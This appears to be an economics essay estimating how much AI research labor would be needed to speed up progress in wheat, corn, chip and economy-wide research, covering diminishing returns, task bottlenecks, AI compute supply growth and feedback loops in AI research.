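Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers who each earn $100,000. It then hires 100 more who are half as productive and earn $50,000 each, so its budget rises from $10 million to $15 million. Dividing the new budget by $100,000, the wage for the original level of ability, gives the correct effort of 150. But the average wage is now $75,000, and dividing by that gives 200, which is the number of employees. Bloom and colleagues divide by the average pay of male graduates, which causes the same error if the average graduate has become less able.

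Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the number of American researchers rose more than sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and that their share of the labor force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The share of workers with a college degree rose from about 10% to 37%. To estimate how these changes affected the average ability of researchers, they built a model in which people decide whether to go to college and whether to become researchers, based partly on their talents. They chose the model's settings to match data on earnings.

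In the data that follow the same people over time, researchers who left for other graduate jobs had earned about 8% less than those who stayed, which suggests that people close to leaving research are weaker than the average researcher. The spread of earnings among graduates also widened, as the model predicts when colleges admit people with a broader range of ability.

According to the model, the average ability of researchers fell by 49%, or about 1.2% a year with continuous compounding. Almost all of the decline came from the expansion of college education. Effective research effort therefore grew by about 1.4% a year, while the number of researchers grew by 2.6%. With TFP growing at 1.5% a year, adjusting for ability lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93.

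If the economy had 10,000 human researchers, AI would have to supply about 1,500 researcher-equivalents to hold the pace for ten years, compared with 2,900 without the correction. The required-effort factor for a tenfold speed-up would fall from about 130 to 40. Even the uncorrected figures are well below those based on Bloom and colleagues, partly because Ekerdt and Wu count people instead of budgets and start in 1960. Subtracting 1.2 points from the 5.1% yearly fall that Bloom and colleagues found would give factors of 1.5 for holding the pace and about 490 for a tenfold speed-up. The correction is close to the one-point wage adjustment that Bloom and colleagues tried.

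The estimate depends on the strong assumption that changes in who went to college and who became a researcher explain all of the widening in graduates' earnings. If pay became more unequal for other reasons, the model exaggerates the fall in ability. However, the model implies that the extra pay from a college degree would have been about 32% higher if graduates' average ability had not declined, which is close to an earlier estimate of around 30%.

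A supplement by Ekerdt and Wu (2026) adds more direct evidence. It compares two national surveys of young people, begun in 1979 and 1997. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower scores on a military aptitude test in the later survey, while other workers' scores showed no such shift. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of each patent. The patent evidence is ambiguous because newer inventors may have less experience or more to learn before they can contribute.

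A laboratory that hires more people may have to accept weaker candidates, but all copies of an AI model are equally able. A β estimated from the number of human researchers therefore overstates how much AI labor a field needs.

Copies can still duplicate one another's work, perhaps more than human teams do. Ekerdt and Wu distinguish this effect, which λ measures, from the decline in researchers' ability. Ability falls when research takes a larger share of the workforce and stops falling once that share stabilizes. Duplication depends on the number of researchers, so it continues as long as that number grows. Later copies may also contribute less if the first ones have taken the tasks that AI does best.

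Differences in ability also affect what one researcher-equivalent means. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) used survey answers to estimate how productive researchers believe they are, and found that the estimate at the 90th percentile was about 30 times the estimate at the 10th. When a few people produce much more than the rest, average output is well above the typical researcher's output, so an AI system that only matched the typical researcher would count as less than one researcher-equivalent.

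### More patents without faster growth

All the estimates of β so far infer the production of ideas from yields, chip density or economic growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separately examines whether research still produces ideas, measured by patents, and whether those ideas still make companies grow.

One study combined census records of nearly all private American employers from 1977 to 2021 with the patents those companies received. Research spending in these data tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat, the same pattern Bloom and colleagues found. Yet patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. They fell among companies listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies relied on, but those companies' share of patents had shrunk from 63% to 55%. Even among listed companies, research spending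 produced more citations by other companies and more "breakthrough" patents, meaning patents that differ from earlier ones and resemble later ones.

Companies' patenting also became more responsive to research spending. In the late 1970s, a company that spent 1% more on research received about 0.26% more patents. By the 2010s, the figure was 0.48%. Fort and colleagues warn that these estimates do not prove the spending caused the patents. They also looked for a general decline in patenting that research spending could not explain, and found a clear one in only two of 18 versions of the analysis.

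If λ were 0.26 for the whole economy, doubling the rate of progress would require an immediate 14-fold rise in effort. If λ were 0.48, the rise would be about fourfold. The company figures are an imperfect guide to λ because they do not show how often companies duplicate one another's research.

The second step has not weakened either. Fort and colleagues compared each company's growth in sales per worker over five years with the growth of its patent stock, adjusting for the company's size and age. Sales per worker tended to grow faster at companies whose patent stock grew faster, and this relationship was strongest in the later years. The growth that remained after accounting for patents declined. Influences common to all companies predicted lower growth after 2002, while companies' own ideas continued to predict positive growth.

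Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because companies keep some inventions secret and patents differ greatly in value. As with bushels, a steady number of patents per researcher adds a smaller percentage to a growing stock each year. If patents per researcher rise as the stock grows, β for patents is below 1, but it can still be above zero. If it is above zero, keeping the patent stock growing at a constant percentage would still take more research every year.

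More research labor might also fail to restore growth. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year, with one percentage point coming from companies' own ideas and the other from everything else. If the second point disappears, growth falls to 1% even though researchers are as productive as before. Research alone could bring growth back to 2% only if ideas contributed twice as much. Research effort would have to at least double right away if λ were 1, or rise about fourfold if λ were 0.48.

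Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be benefiting less from one another's ideas. If so, an AI system could help the company that owns it as much as a human researcher once did, but add less to overall economic growth. Changes in regulation or competition could also hold growth back, and more research would not remove those obstacles.

The cause of the decline in research productivity matters most for large speed-ups. Under the law of motion, research gets harder because technology advances. Clancy mentions other possible causes, including an aging scientific workforce, companies doing less basic science, and pressure on scientists to collect citations. These changes happen over time regardless of how fast technology advances.

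If such causes explained the whole decline, ten years of progress at ten times the usual pace would bring ten years of decline instead of a hundred. The required-effort factor would be m^(1/λ) · exp(d·T/λ), so m would no longer appear inside the exponential. With λ at 1, a tenfold speed-up of the American economy for ten years would take about 17 times the present effort instead of 1,600. An economy with 10,000 human researchers would need about 157,000 AI researcher-equivalents instead of 16 million. Holding the present pace would still take 1.7 times today's effort, because both explanations predict the same decline at that pace.

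## How many AI systems does it take to supply the missing labor?

If AI could do everything a researcher does, doubling the American economy's pace of progress for ten years would take about 45,500 AI researcher-equivalents for every 10,000 people in research. If AI could do only half of a researcher's tasks, there might be no number large enough. Subtracting the human researchers from the total effort a field needs correctly shows how much work AI must do only if AI can replace people at every task. In crop research, for example, software can read papers and analyze data, but people still have to plant the corn and wait for it to grow.

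The examples below keep 10,000 human researchers in each field. Unless otherwise noted, the goal is to progress at double the usual pace for ten years. This takes 3.9 times the present research effort in wheat, 5.5 times in the economy, 7.8 times in chips and 14.5 times in corn.

### Multiplying human and AI work

Economists often combine two inputs that depend on each other as a weighted product:

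effort = H^(1−a) · M^a

H is human work, M is AI work, and a, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on AI. If H stays fixed, multiplying effort by F requires multiplying M by F^(1/a). If a is 0.5, for example, M must grow by a factor of F^2.

| Weight on AI (a) | Wheat | US economy | Chips | Corn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | 31 | 61 | 210 |
| 0.25 | 220 | 950 | 3,700 | 44,000 |

Corn needs 3.7 times as much total effort as wheat. The increase in AI work it needs is 14 times as large as wheat's if the weight is 0.5, and almost 200 times as large if the weight is 0.25.

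These are multiples of the AI work a field already uses, so a 210-fold increase could be small in absolute terms in a field that has barely started using AI. The formula can only describe fields that already rely on AI, because it implies that a field without AI does no research, which was false before AI existed.

A weighted product has no ceiling, because enough AI work can make up for any shortage of people. The model of scientific productivity in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), *AI in Science*, has no ceiling either. It multiplies a team's productivity at four stages: finding questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. A team that becomes ten times as productive at one stage becomes ten times as productive overall, though a team that is very bad at one stage achieves little even if it is good at the others.

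### Tasks that AI cannot do

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, sets out a model in which the tasks left to people can put a ceiling on progress. (This is a different economist from Charles Jones, who proposed the law of motion.) Research in the model consists of many tasks, and AI's effect depends on:

- the share of tasks that AI performs
- how productive AI is at those tasks, relative to its cost
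- the strength of bottlenecks, which a parameter θ (theta, unrelated to the constant in the law of motion) measures

θ determines what kind of average turns the output of separate tasks into progress. At 1 it is the ordinary average, and a big success at one task can make up for failure at another. At −1 it is the harmonic average, in which the weakest tasks count for most. As θ falls toward minus infinity, the slowest task alone sets the pace.

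Suppose AI takes over half of the tasks and does them infinitely well. Progress doubles, because the harmonic average of 1 and infinity is 2, an example Benjamin Jones gives in a talk, the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026). The researchers who used to do the automated half can also move to the other half, so twice as much of it gets done and progress doubles again, for a fourfold total gain. If the slowest task alone sets the pace, only moving the researchers helps, and the total gain is twofold.

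For a fixed number of researchers and AI that starts from nothing, the ceiling on effort is therefore

- 1/(1 − share)² when θ is −1
- 1/(1 − share) when the slowest task sets the pace

Inverting these formulas gives the smallest share of tasks that AI must take over to reach a target, even if it does them instantly and for free.

| Target for ten years | Bottlenecks | Wheat | US economy | Chips | Corn |
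|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold pace | θ = −1 | 15% | 23% | 29% | 39% |
| Hold pace | strongest | 28% | 40% | 49% | 63% |
| Double pace | θ = −1 | 49% | 58% | 64% | 74% |
| Double pace | strongest | 74% | 82% | 87% | 93% |
| Tenfold pace | θ = −1 | 93.9% | 97.5% | 98.9% | 99.8% |

With the strongest bottlenecks, wheat research could still double its pace if people kept about a quarter of the tasks. In corn research, they could keep only 7%.

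Benjamin Jones calculates that AI would have to take over about half of the research tasks people now do before research could speed up tenfold, assuming a θ of −1 and that machines already account for a third of research spending. If AI took over 60% of those tasks, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and at 80%, about 10 times. These figures apply to the start of the speed-up. Sustaining it for a decade would take much more automation, because research would get harder ten times as fast.

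### Counting the systems

Real AI systems are not infinitely productive, so the share of tasks they can do also affects how many a field needs. Count one "AI worker" as enough AI to match one average researcher at the tasks AI can do. An AI system that is twice as good counts as two. With θ at −1, M AI workers and H people produce

effort = 1 / (share²/M + (1 − share)²/H)

The table shows how many AI workers would double each field's pace for ten years.

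| Tasks AI can do | Wheat | US economy | Chips | Corn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 28,700 | 45,500 | 67,900 | 135,000 |
| 75% | 28,700 | 47,700 | 85,400 | 861,000 |
| 70% | 29,100 | 54,300 | 128,000 | impossible |
| 60% | 36,600 | 177,000 | impossible | impossible |

If AI can do only 75% of the tasks, the bottleneck barely affects wheat research, because AI would have done about three quarters of the work anyway. In corn, people have so little time for the remaining quarter that extra AI work achieves little. Corn then needs 6.4 AI workers for each researcher-equivalent, while wheat needs one. The gap between the two fields widens from a factor of 4.7 to a factor of 30. If AI can do only 70% of the tasks, corn cannot reach the target with any number of AI workers.

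The gap in results is much smaller. If AI did half of the tasks in every field infinitely well, with θ at −1, wheat could progress at 2.0 times its usual pace for ten years, the economy at 1.7 times, chips at 1.5 times and corn at 1.2 times. With the strongest bottlenecks, wheat would progress at 1.3 times its usual pace and corn at about 0.9 times.

The calculations above assume that the same share of tasks is automated in every field, which is unlikely. Benjamin Jones expects superintelligent AI to speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise predicts that formal and theoretical fields will speed up first because computers can check their results.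 Crop research depends on field trials, so corn may have both the steepest fall in research productivity and a low share of tasks that AI can do.

### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The value of −1 comes from a study by Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, who estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were negative in every field, with a median of about −1. But the study compared teams of different people, and the differences between colleagues are tiny compared with the difference between a researcher and a machine that works a million times faster. Applying the estimate to AI assumes that θ stays the same across that range.

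Some historical evidence supports this. A computer can run in seconds a statistical analysis that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economists do not seem to be learning about the economy ten times as fast as they used to. Benjamin Jones takes this as a sign of strong bottlenecks, though he admits it is hard to say how to measure such progress. The evidence is also weaker if research was getting harder at the same time, because statistical software could then have made a large difference by keeping progress from slowing down.

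Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply the same idea to the whole economy. They call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links" and measure their strength by σ, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A σ of 0.5 corresponds to a θ of −1. They mostly use a σ of 0.3, which makes it even harder for one task to make up for another.

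Software is about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinite productivity in all software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 50% if σ is 0.5 and by 18% if σ is 0.3.

Benjamin Jones gets a much larger speedup from the same inputs. If a third of research spending goes to machines and they become infinitely productive, progress speeds up by 125% with bottlenecks of the same strength. The results differ because his calculation moves money from the automated tasks to the remaining ones, whereas Jones and Tonetti leave the remaining tasks as they were.

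For AI research labor, that difference depends on whether researchers can change jobs. For example, a programmer whose work AI takes over may be unable to run a crop trial. If no researchers can change jobs, the ceiling with θ at −1 drops from 1/(1 − share)² to 1/(1 − share), the same as with the strongest bottlenecks. Doubling the economy's pace for ten years would then require AI to do at least 82% of the tasks instead of 58%. Retraining researchers could therefore matter as much as improving the AI.

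Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if machines had kept improving but had done only the tasks they already did in 1950, American private businesses would have lost at least 87% of their TFP growth between 1950 and 2023. This fits Benjamin Jones's conclusion that the range of tasks matters more than skill at a few of them. The estimate relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks machines took over and when, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". If automation was half as fast as estimated, the measured advantage of machines over people in productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

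They then simulate the future, assuming that AI helps produce both goods and ideas and that research gets harder at about the rate Bloom and colleagues found. If automation continues as it has in the past, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and every task can eventually be automated, growth accelerates until income becomes infinite in the model around 2060.

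Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to how seriously people take such bottlenecks. People also disagree about when automation will arrive. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, expects automation to come sooner than the paper does, and so expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Bayesian Investor found in the paper. Someone could accept every formula in the weak-links model and still expect very fast growth if they believe AI will soon do nearly all tasks.

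### Getting more from each experiment

The ceilings apply only if AI does not improve the productivity of the tasks it leaves to people. But AI could help researchers choose better experiments, so that they learn more in a year from the same laboratory. If each experiment became k times as useful, the ceiling would be k times as high. With half of the tasks automated and the strongest bottlenecks, doubling the pace for ten years would require the remaining work to become at least 2.8 times as productive in the economy and at least 7.2 times as productive in corn.

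Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two candidates, and Co-Scientist, an AI system that generates and ranks hypotheses, picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's choices helped, but two of Co-Scientist's did. If that success rate were typical, a laboratory with the same staff would find far more promising drugs. But the comparison covered only five drugs for one disease, and a drug that works on cells still has to go through animal tests and clinical trials.

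Choosing experiments well also means skipping some. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once reasoning is abundant, the main problem is deciding which hypotheses to test, and that the choice should depend on how plausible each one is, the cost of testing it and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. Some questions need no new experiment, and Google DeepMind suggests that AI agents with secure access to existing datasets could finish in days an analysis that now takes years of doctoral work.

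Laboratories can also automate experiments. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist interviewed in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, says this works mostly for some chemistry experiments and is much harder for work with animals. Robots also can't make cells grow faster. Better choices and reused data can raise the ceiling for crop research, but researchers still have to grow a new corn variety for multiple seasons.

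### What AI contributes now

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. If they put all of it back, a scientist with a 40-hour week would do 40 hours of work in 33, which would multiply their research effort by about 1.2.

That would offset about two years of falling research productivity in corn, three in chips, four in the economy and six in wheat. It is a one-time gain, so AI would have to save more time every year to keep offsetting the decline. To hold a field's pace for ten years with saved time alone, AI would eventually have to save each researcher about 25 hours out of 40 in corn, 20 in chips, 16 in the economy and 11 in wheat.

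The factor of 1.2 is probably too high as a measure of time saved. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Among those who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. If that checking has not already been subtracted from the seven hours saved, and it takes a quarter of them, the factor falls to 1.15, enough to offset 1.4 years in corn. But the hours saved exclude work that scientists could not have done without AI, such as writing their own software tools.

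The effect on progress also depends on which hours AI saves. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up over half of academic scientists' use of ChatGPT for research. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study of 207,000 research sessions that Benjamin Jones co-led, found a similar concentration. According to a Korean summary of the study, PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), scientists used Claude mainly for data analysis and writing, and much less for generating ideas and collecting data, the tasks they considered most important. If those tasks are the bottlenecks, progress will speed up by less than one would expect from the hours saved.

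Scientists may be using only part of what AI can already do. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告：全球科研产出或拉爆16倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same study, says current AI could take over 27% to 52% of the working hours in a research project, with a median of 38%. Seven hours out of 40 is about 18%, which is below that range. In Anthropic's scenarios, fully using current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every step that isn't physical multiplies it by 15 or 16. A factor of 15 would be just enough to double the pace of corn research for a decade. But the scenario is for fields with almost no physical steps, and Anthropic presents the figures as consequences of its assumptions, not as forecasts.

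AI research has few physical steps, but the hard part can be finding the right idea. If a better training method depended on a single insight, many copies of a model that all failed to produce it might be worth less than one researcher who did.

Elsewhere, ideas are already piling up faster than scientists can test them. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about 44% of scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. For these scientists, more AI systems that produce hypotheses would mostly add to the backlog, unless the AI was also better at picking the ones worth testing.

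Mathematics avoids much of this problem because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. But people have become a different kind of bottleneck there. Thang Luong, who led a project on AI-written proofs at Google DeepMind, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than mathematicians can review them.

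## Can the supply of AI research labor grow fast enough?

Making corn research ten times as fast for a decade would take about 199,000 times its present effort. Human research labor grows by a few percent a year, so it would take centuries to increase that much. AI labor has been growing by multiples, and if it grew fivefold every year, it would get there in less than eight years.

### A century in a decade

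*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, March 2025) compares the demand for research labor with its supply across the whole economy. It estimates that making a century of technological progress in ten years would take about 600 times the current research effort. On its conservative assumptions, AI research labor grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research labor.

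MacAskill and Moorhouse use the law of motion with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. They define a century of progress as the progress the economy would make in a hundred years if research effort kept growing by 4% a year. In steady growth, TFP then rises by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

The β of 2.4 is the 3.1 that Bloom and colleagues published, re-estimated for a λ of 0.75, so it applies only with that λ. Combining a β of 2.4 with a λ of 1 gives only about 520 times the present effort for a tenfold speed-up, which is too low because a λ of 1 assumes no duplication of research.

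The notes to the paper derive the 600 in two steps:

- Raising the rate of progress tenfold at once takes 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5 times the effort.
- Research then gets harder ten times as fast, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%. Over ten years that is 1.4^10, or 28.9.

The product is about 620, which is the multiple of present effort needed for a sudden tenfold speed-up held at a constant pace. With the figures of Bloom and colleagues, the multiple is about 1,600. The table changes one assumption at a time to get from one number to the other.

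| Assumptions | Required-effort factor |
|---|---|
| Research productivity falls 5.1% a year, λ = 1 | 1,600 |
| Research productivity falls 4% a year, λ = 1 | 550 |
| The same fall, λ = 0.75 | 1,180 |
| The same, with effort growing 40% once a year | 620 |

The yearly fall is smaller because MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that TFP growth has been steady, whereas Bloom and colleagues measured a slowdown. The last step is harder to defend. A hundred years of 4% growth multiplies effort by about 50, while ten years of 40% growth multiplies it by 29. Since the economy must grow as much as it would have in a century at the old pace, the factor of 50 is the right one, and the requirement is closer to 1,100.

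Nobody can add twenty times the world's research labor overnight, so MacAskill and Moorhouse also look for a constant growth rate that would produce a century of progress in a decade. They estimate about 100% a year, which multiplies effort by 1,024 over the decade. Solving the law of motion in continuous time gives a somewhat higher rate. Doubling effort every year produces about 81 years' worth of ordinary progress, and the full century takes growth of about 120% a year, ending at 2,700 times the present effort. The gradual path needs more labor at the end because so little progress happens in the first few years, but over the whole decade it uses only about a fifth more labor than the sudden jump.

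These corrections raise the requirement by a factor of two to four, which is small compared with the growth in supply that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. They estimated in 2025 that the number of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year, because computing power for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling tenfold a year. To estimate the fall in cost, they compared the price of GPT-3.5 in late 2022, $20 per million tokens (fragments of words), with the price of a better model less than three years later, about $0.04.

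Their conservative case is much slower. It assumes that power shortages have stopped the growth of training runs and that AI does not speed up its own development. Software still makes models 2.5 times as efficient each year and computing power for running them doubles, so AI labor grows fivefold a year and ten-million-fold in a decade. (The paper also says that AI labor is growing 600 times as fast as human labor. That is a different 600: growth of 2,400% a year divided by 4%.)

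MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that ten million times the research effort would raise TFP to about 50 times its starting level over the decade, which is more than three hundred years of progress at the usual pace. The same assumptions give about 280 years in continuous time. This supply is about 16,000 times the 600-fold requirement but yields only about three times the progress.

AI labor in this calculation means the work of remote researchers, who can think and write but can't run a laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and equipment will hold progress back, but not enough to prevent a century of progress in a decade. In a note, they consider a more pessimistic assumption, that the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, as it might if most of the remaining work had to happen in sequence. They assume that, at the present level of effort, 1% more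 effort speeds up progress by 0.75%. A tenfold speed-up then takes about 163,000 times the present effort, which would take seven and a half years to reach if effort grew fivefold each year. Averaged over the decade, however, progress would be only about seven times as fast as usual. This calculation is still optimistic in one way, because it sets β to zero, which means research never gets harder.

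### What one β for the whole economy hides

An economy can achieve a century's worth of TFP growth in ten years even if many fields make less progress than that. Like Benjamin Jones, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that depend on slow experiments, but their model uses a single β for all fields, so it can't represent these differences.

Even if AI were equally useful in every field, fields with steeper diminishing returns would speed up less. Suppose every field had 620 times its present research effort by year ten, with λ at 1 and effort rising on a path that keeps the speed-up constant. Throughout the decade, wheat would progress at 12 times its usual pace, the American economy at 8.4 times, chips at 6.7 times and corn at 4.9 times.

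Ten million times the present research effort would speed up progress 38-fold for wheat, 25-fold for the economy, 19-fold for chips and 14-fold for corn. All four speed-ups are more than tenfold, so differences in β would no longer determine which fields made a century of progress. Those differences would matter a great deal if the supply were only hundreds or thousands of times the present effort.

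### Turning multiples into years

There are now measurements of how fast the capacity to run AI systems has been growing. In November 2026 Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, based on chip sales and an index of how well each chip serves models. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, and inference means running a model after it has been trained.)

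If supply multiplies by a fixed amount each year, the time it takes to reach a required-effort factor is

years = ln(factor) / ln(yearly growth)

The table applies this to a tenfold speed-up lasting ten years, at the recent rate of growth and at one doubling a year. The last two columns instead show how long a field would take to make a hundred years of ordinary progress if its effort grew at each rate and it used the labor as it became available.

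| Field | Factor for tenfold pace | Years to reach it at 4.6-fold a year | Years to reach it at 2-fold a year | Years to make a century of progress at 4.6-fold | Years to make a century of progress at 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 270 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| US economy | 1,600 | 5 | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| Chips | 9,000 | 6 | 13 | 6 | 13 |
| Corn | 199,000 | 8 | 18 | 8 | 17 |

Corn needs more than 700 times as much AI research labor as wheat, but at the recent growth rate the supply would meet corn's requirement only four years after wheat's. If the supply doubled every year, the gap would be nine or ten years. All four fields would make a century of progress in less than a decade at the recent rate, but only wheat would at the slower one.

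Growing supply has a similar effect on the uncertainty about λ. If λ is 0.2 instead of 1, the immediate jump in effort needed for a tenfold speed-up rises from 10-fold to 100,000-fold. That adds about six years of waiting if supply grows 4.6-fold a year and about thirteen if it doubles each year. So for a large speed-up, uncertainty about λ could change the wait by as much as the difference between wheat and corn does, or more.

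The number of years also depends on how much of the research AI already does. The table assumes that a field's total research effort is already growing at the stated rate, which can happen only once AI does about as much of the work as people do. If AI now contributed 1% as much as human researchers, every field would need about three more years if AI labor grew 4.6-fold a year, and about seven more if it doubled each year. The order of the fields and the gaps between them would stay the same.

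After the initial rise, research effort that grows at a continuous rate s can sustain progress at s/d times the usual pace, where d is the yearly fall in research productivity. Doubling research effort every year (a continuous rate of 69%) would sustain about 21 times the usual pace in wheat, 14 in the economy, 10 in chips and 7 in corn. Corn research could therefore speed up tenfold for a time if a large stock of AI labor arrived at once, but it could sustain that pace only if supply more than doubled every year.

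All of this assumes that AI can do all of the research tasks. If people must still do a fixed share of them, some targets can't be reached, even by waiting for more capacity.

### Will the growth continue, and will it go to research?

The 4.6-fold increase is probably a high point. According to Li, computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 came from chips that run agents better than their raw speed would suggest. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that such gains can be much larger than gains in raw speed, but there is no reason to expect one every year. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of chips can't grow much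 faster for long.

Local opposition and power shortages could slow growth further. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data center projects that developers canceled in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback.

But these figures count only hardware. A better model would do more research on the same chips, and a more efficient one would let more copies run on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute most of their estimated 25-fold growth to such improvements. Even if hardware capacity only doubled each year, the research labor it supplied could grow several times as fast.

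The supply of AI labor is already large. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used the expected supply of the high-speed memory that AI chips need to estimate how many chips manufacturers could build from 2025 through 2027. Agents running the most capable models on those chips around the clock would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. Agents running a cheaper model would work as many hours as about 8 billion.

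MacAskill and Moorhouse use a figure of roughly ten million researchers worldwide. If the agents ran the most capable models, a tenth of their hours would therefore equal between 1.4 and 7 times the hours of all human researchers. Li and Bye count only hours. They note that agents can work much faster than people, but that the quality of agents' work varies.

Researchers have to compete for these agents with everyone else who uses them. Epoch AI expects a "compute crunch" if current trends continue, which would raise the price of the best models and push ordinary users toward smaller ones. A crop laboratory with a fixed budget might then get little of the added capacity, at least until the smaller models matched the best ones.

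AI companies are in a better position because they can assign their own computing power to research. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured how much OpenAI's researchers used coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay. Doubling every month is about 4,000-fold growth a year, far faster than any company can add chips. Most of the increase must therefore come from giving agents a larger share of the computing power or from using models that cost more per chip. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share can't keep growing at this rate, because even if it had reached only 1% by then, another 100-fold rise would bring it to 100%. After that, research labor could grow only as fast as computing capacity and efficiency.

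A field that uses little AI today could make the same one-time gain by increasing its share of the world's AI capacity. Raising that share tenfold would have the same effect as about a year and a half of growth in total capacity at the recent rate. For small fields such as wheat research, who gets the capacity may matter more for several years than how fast the total grows.

### Research on AI itself

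Better AI systems can do more AI research, so progress in AI adds to the field's own research effort, which doesn't happen in corn breeding.

This kind of feedback doesn't have to lead to runaway growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a photocopier from 1959. It saved researchers, including those designing the next photocopier at Xerox, trips to the library, but the feedback died out almost at once.

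The case where AI does all the research shows why r decides the outcome. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing power it needs for a given result, and suppose that doubling A doubles the amount of AI research labor. Then S is proportional to A, and the law of motion becomes

g = constant · A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r is below 1, each doubling of A takes longer than the last, even with no people involved. Erdil and colleagues' median estimates of r for four areas of software are between 1.1 and 3.5, but three of the four 90% ranges extend below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that such a loop would accelerate.

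Today people still do much of the work, and experiments use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition. AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

r × (rise in research effort per unit of AI capability) × (rise in capability per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks into a single scale. Judging from past models, each 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives an r of 1. The condition then holds if one more point on the index raises research effort by about 15%.

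A model that scores one point higher adds 15% to research effort. With an r of 1, this eventually makes AI software 15% more efficient. At 0.065 points per percent, that efficiency gain raises the next model's score by about one point, so each gain leads to another of about the same size.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9%. They start in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Models then gained 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives about 9% per point. At that rate, each point leads to about 0.56 of another, which leads to a smaller gain, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points. The loop therefore more than doubles the effect of any outside push but can't sustain itself.

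The 9% could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' fourfold estimate is very likely inflated. That estimate applies only to people's own tasks, while research effort also includes computing power. If people's work made up a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in that work would raise research effort by only about 3% per point. But the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, each would have added about 15%, and the loop would have been at the threshold by the end.

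The 15% threshold is no more certain, because it depends on r. They list several estimates of how quickly AI algorithms improve, and the table shows what each would imply if research effort tripled every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research effort that each point must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.4 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
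| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

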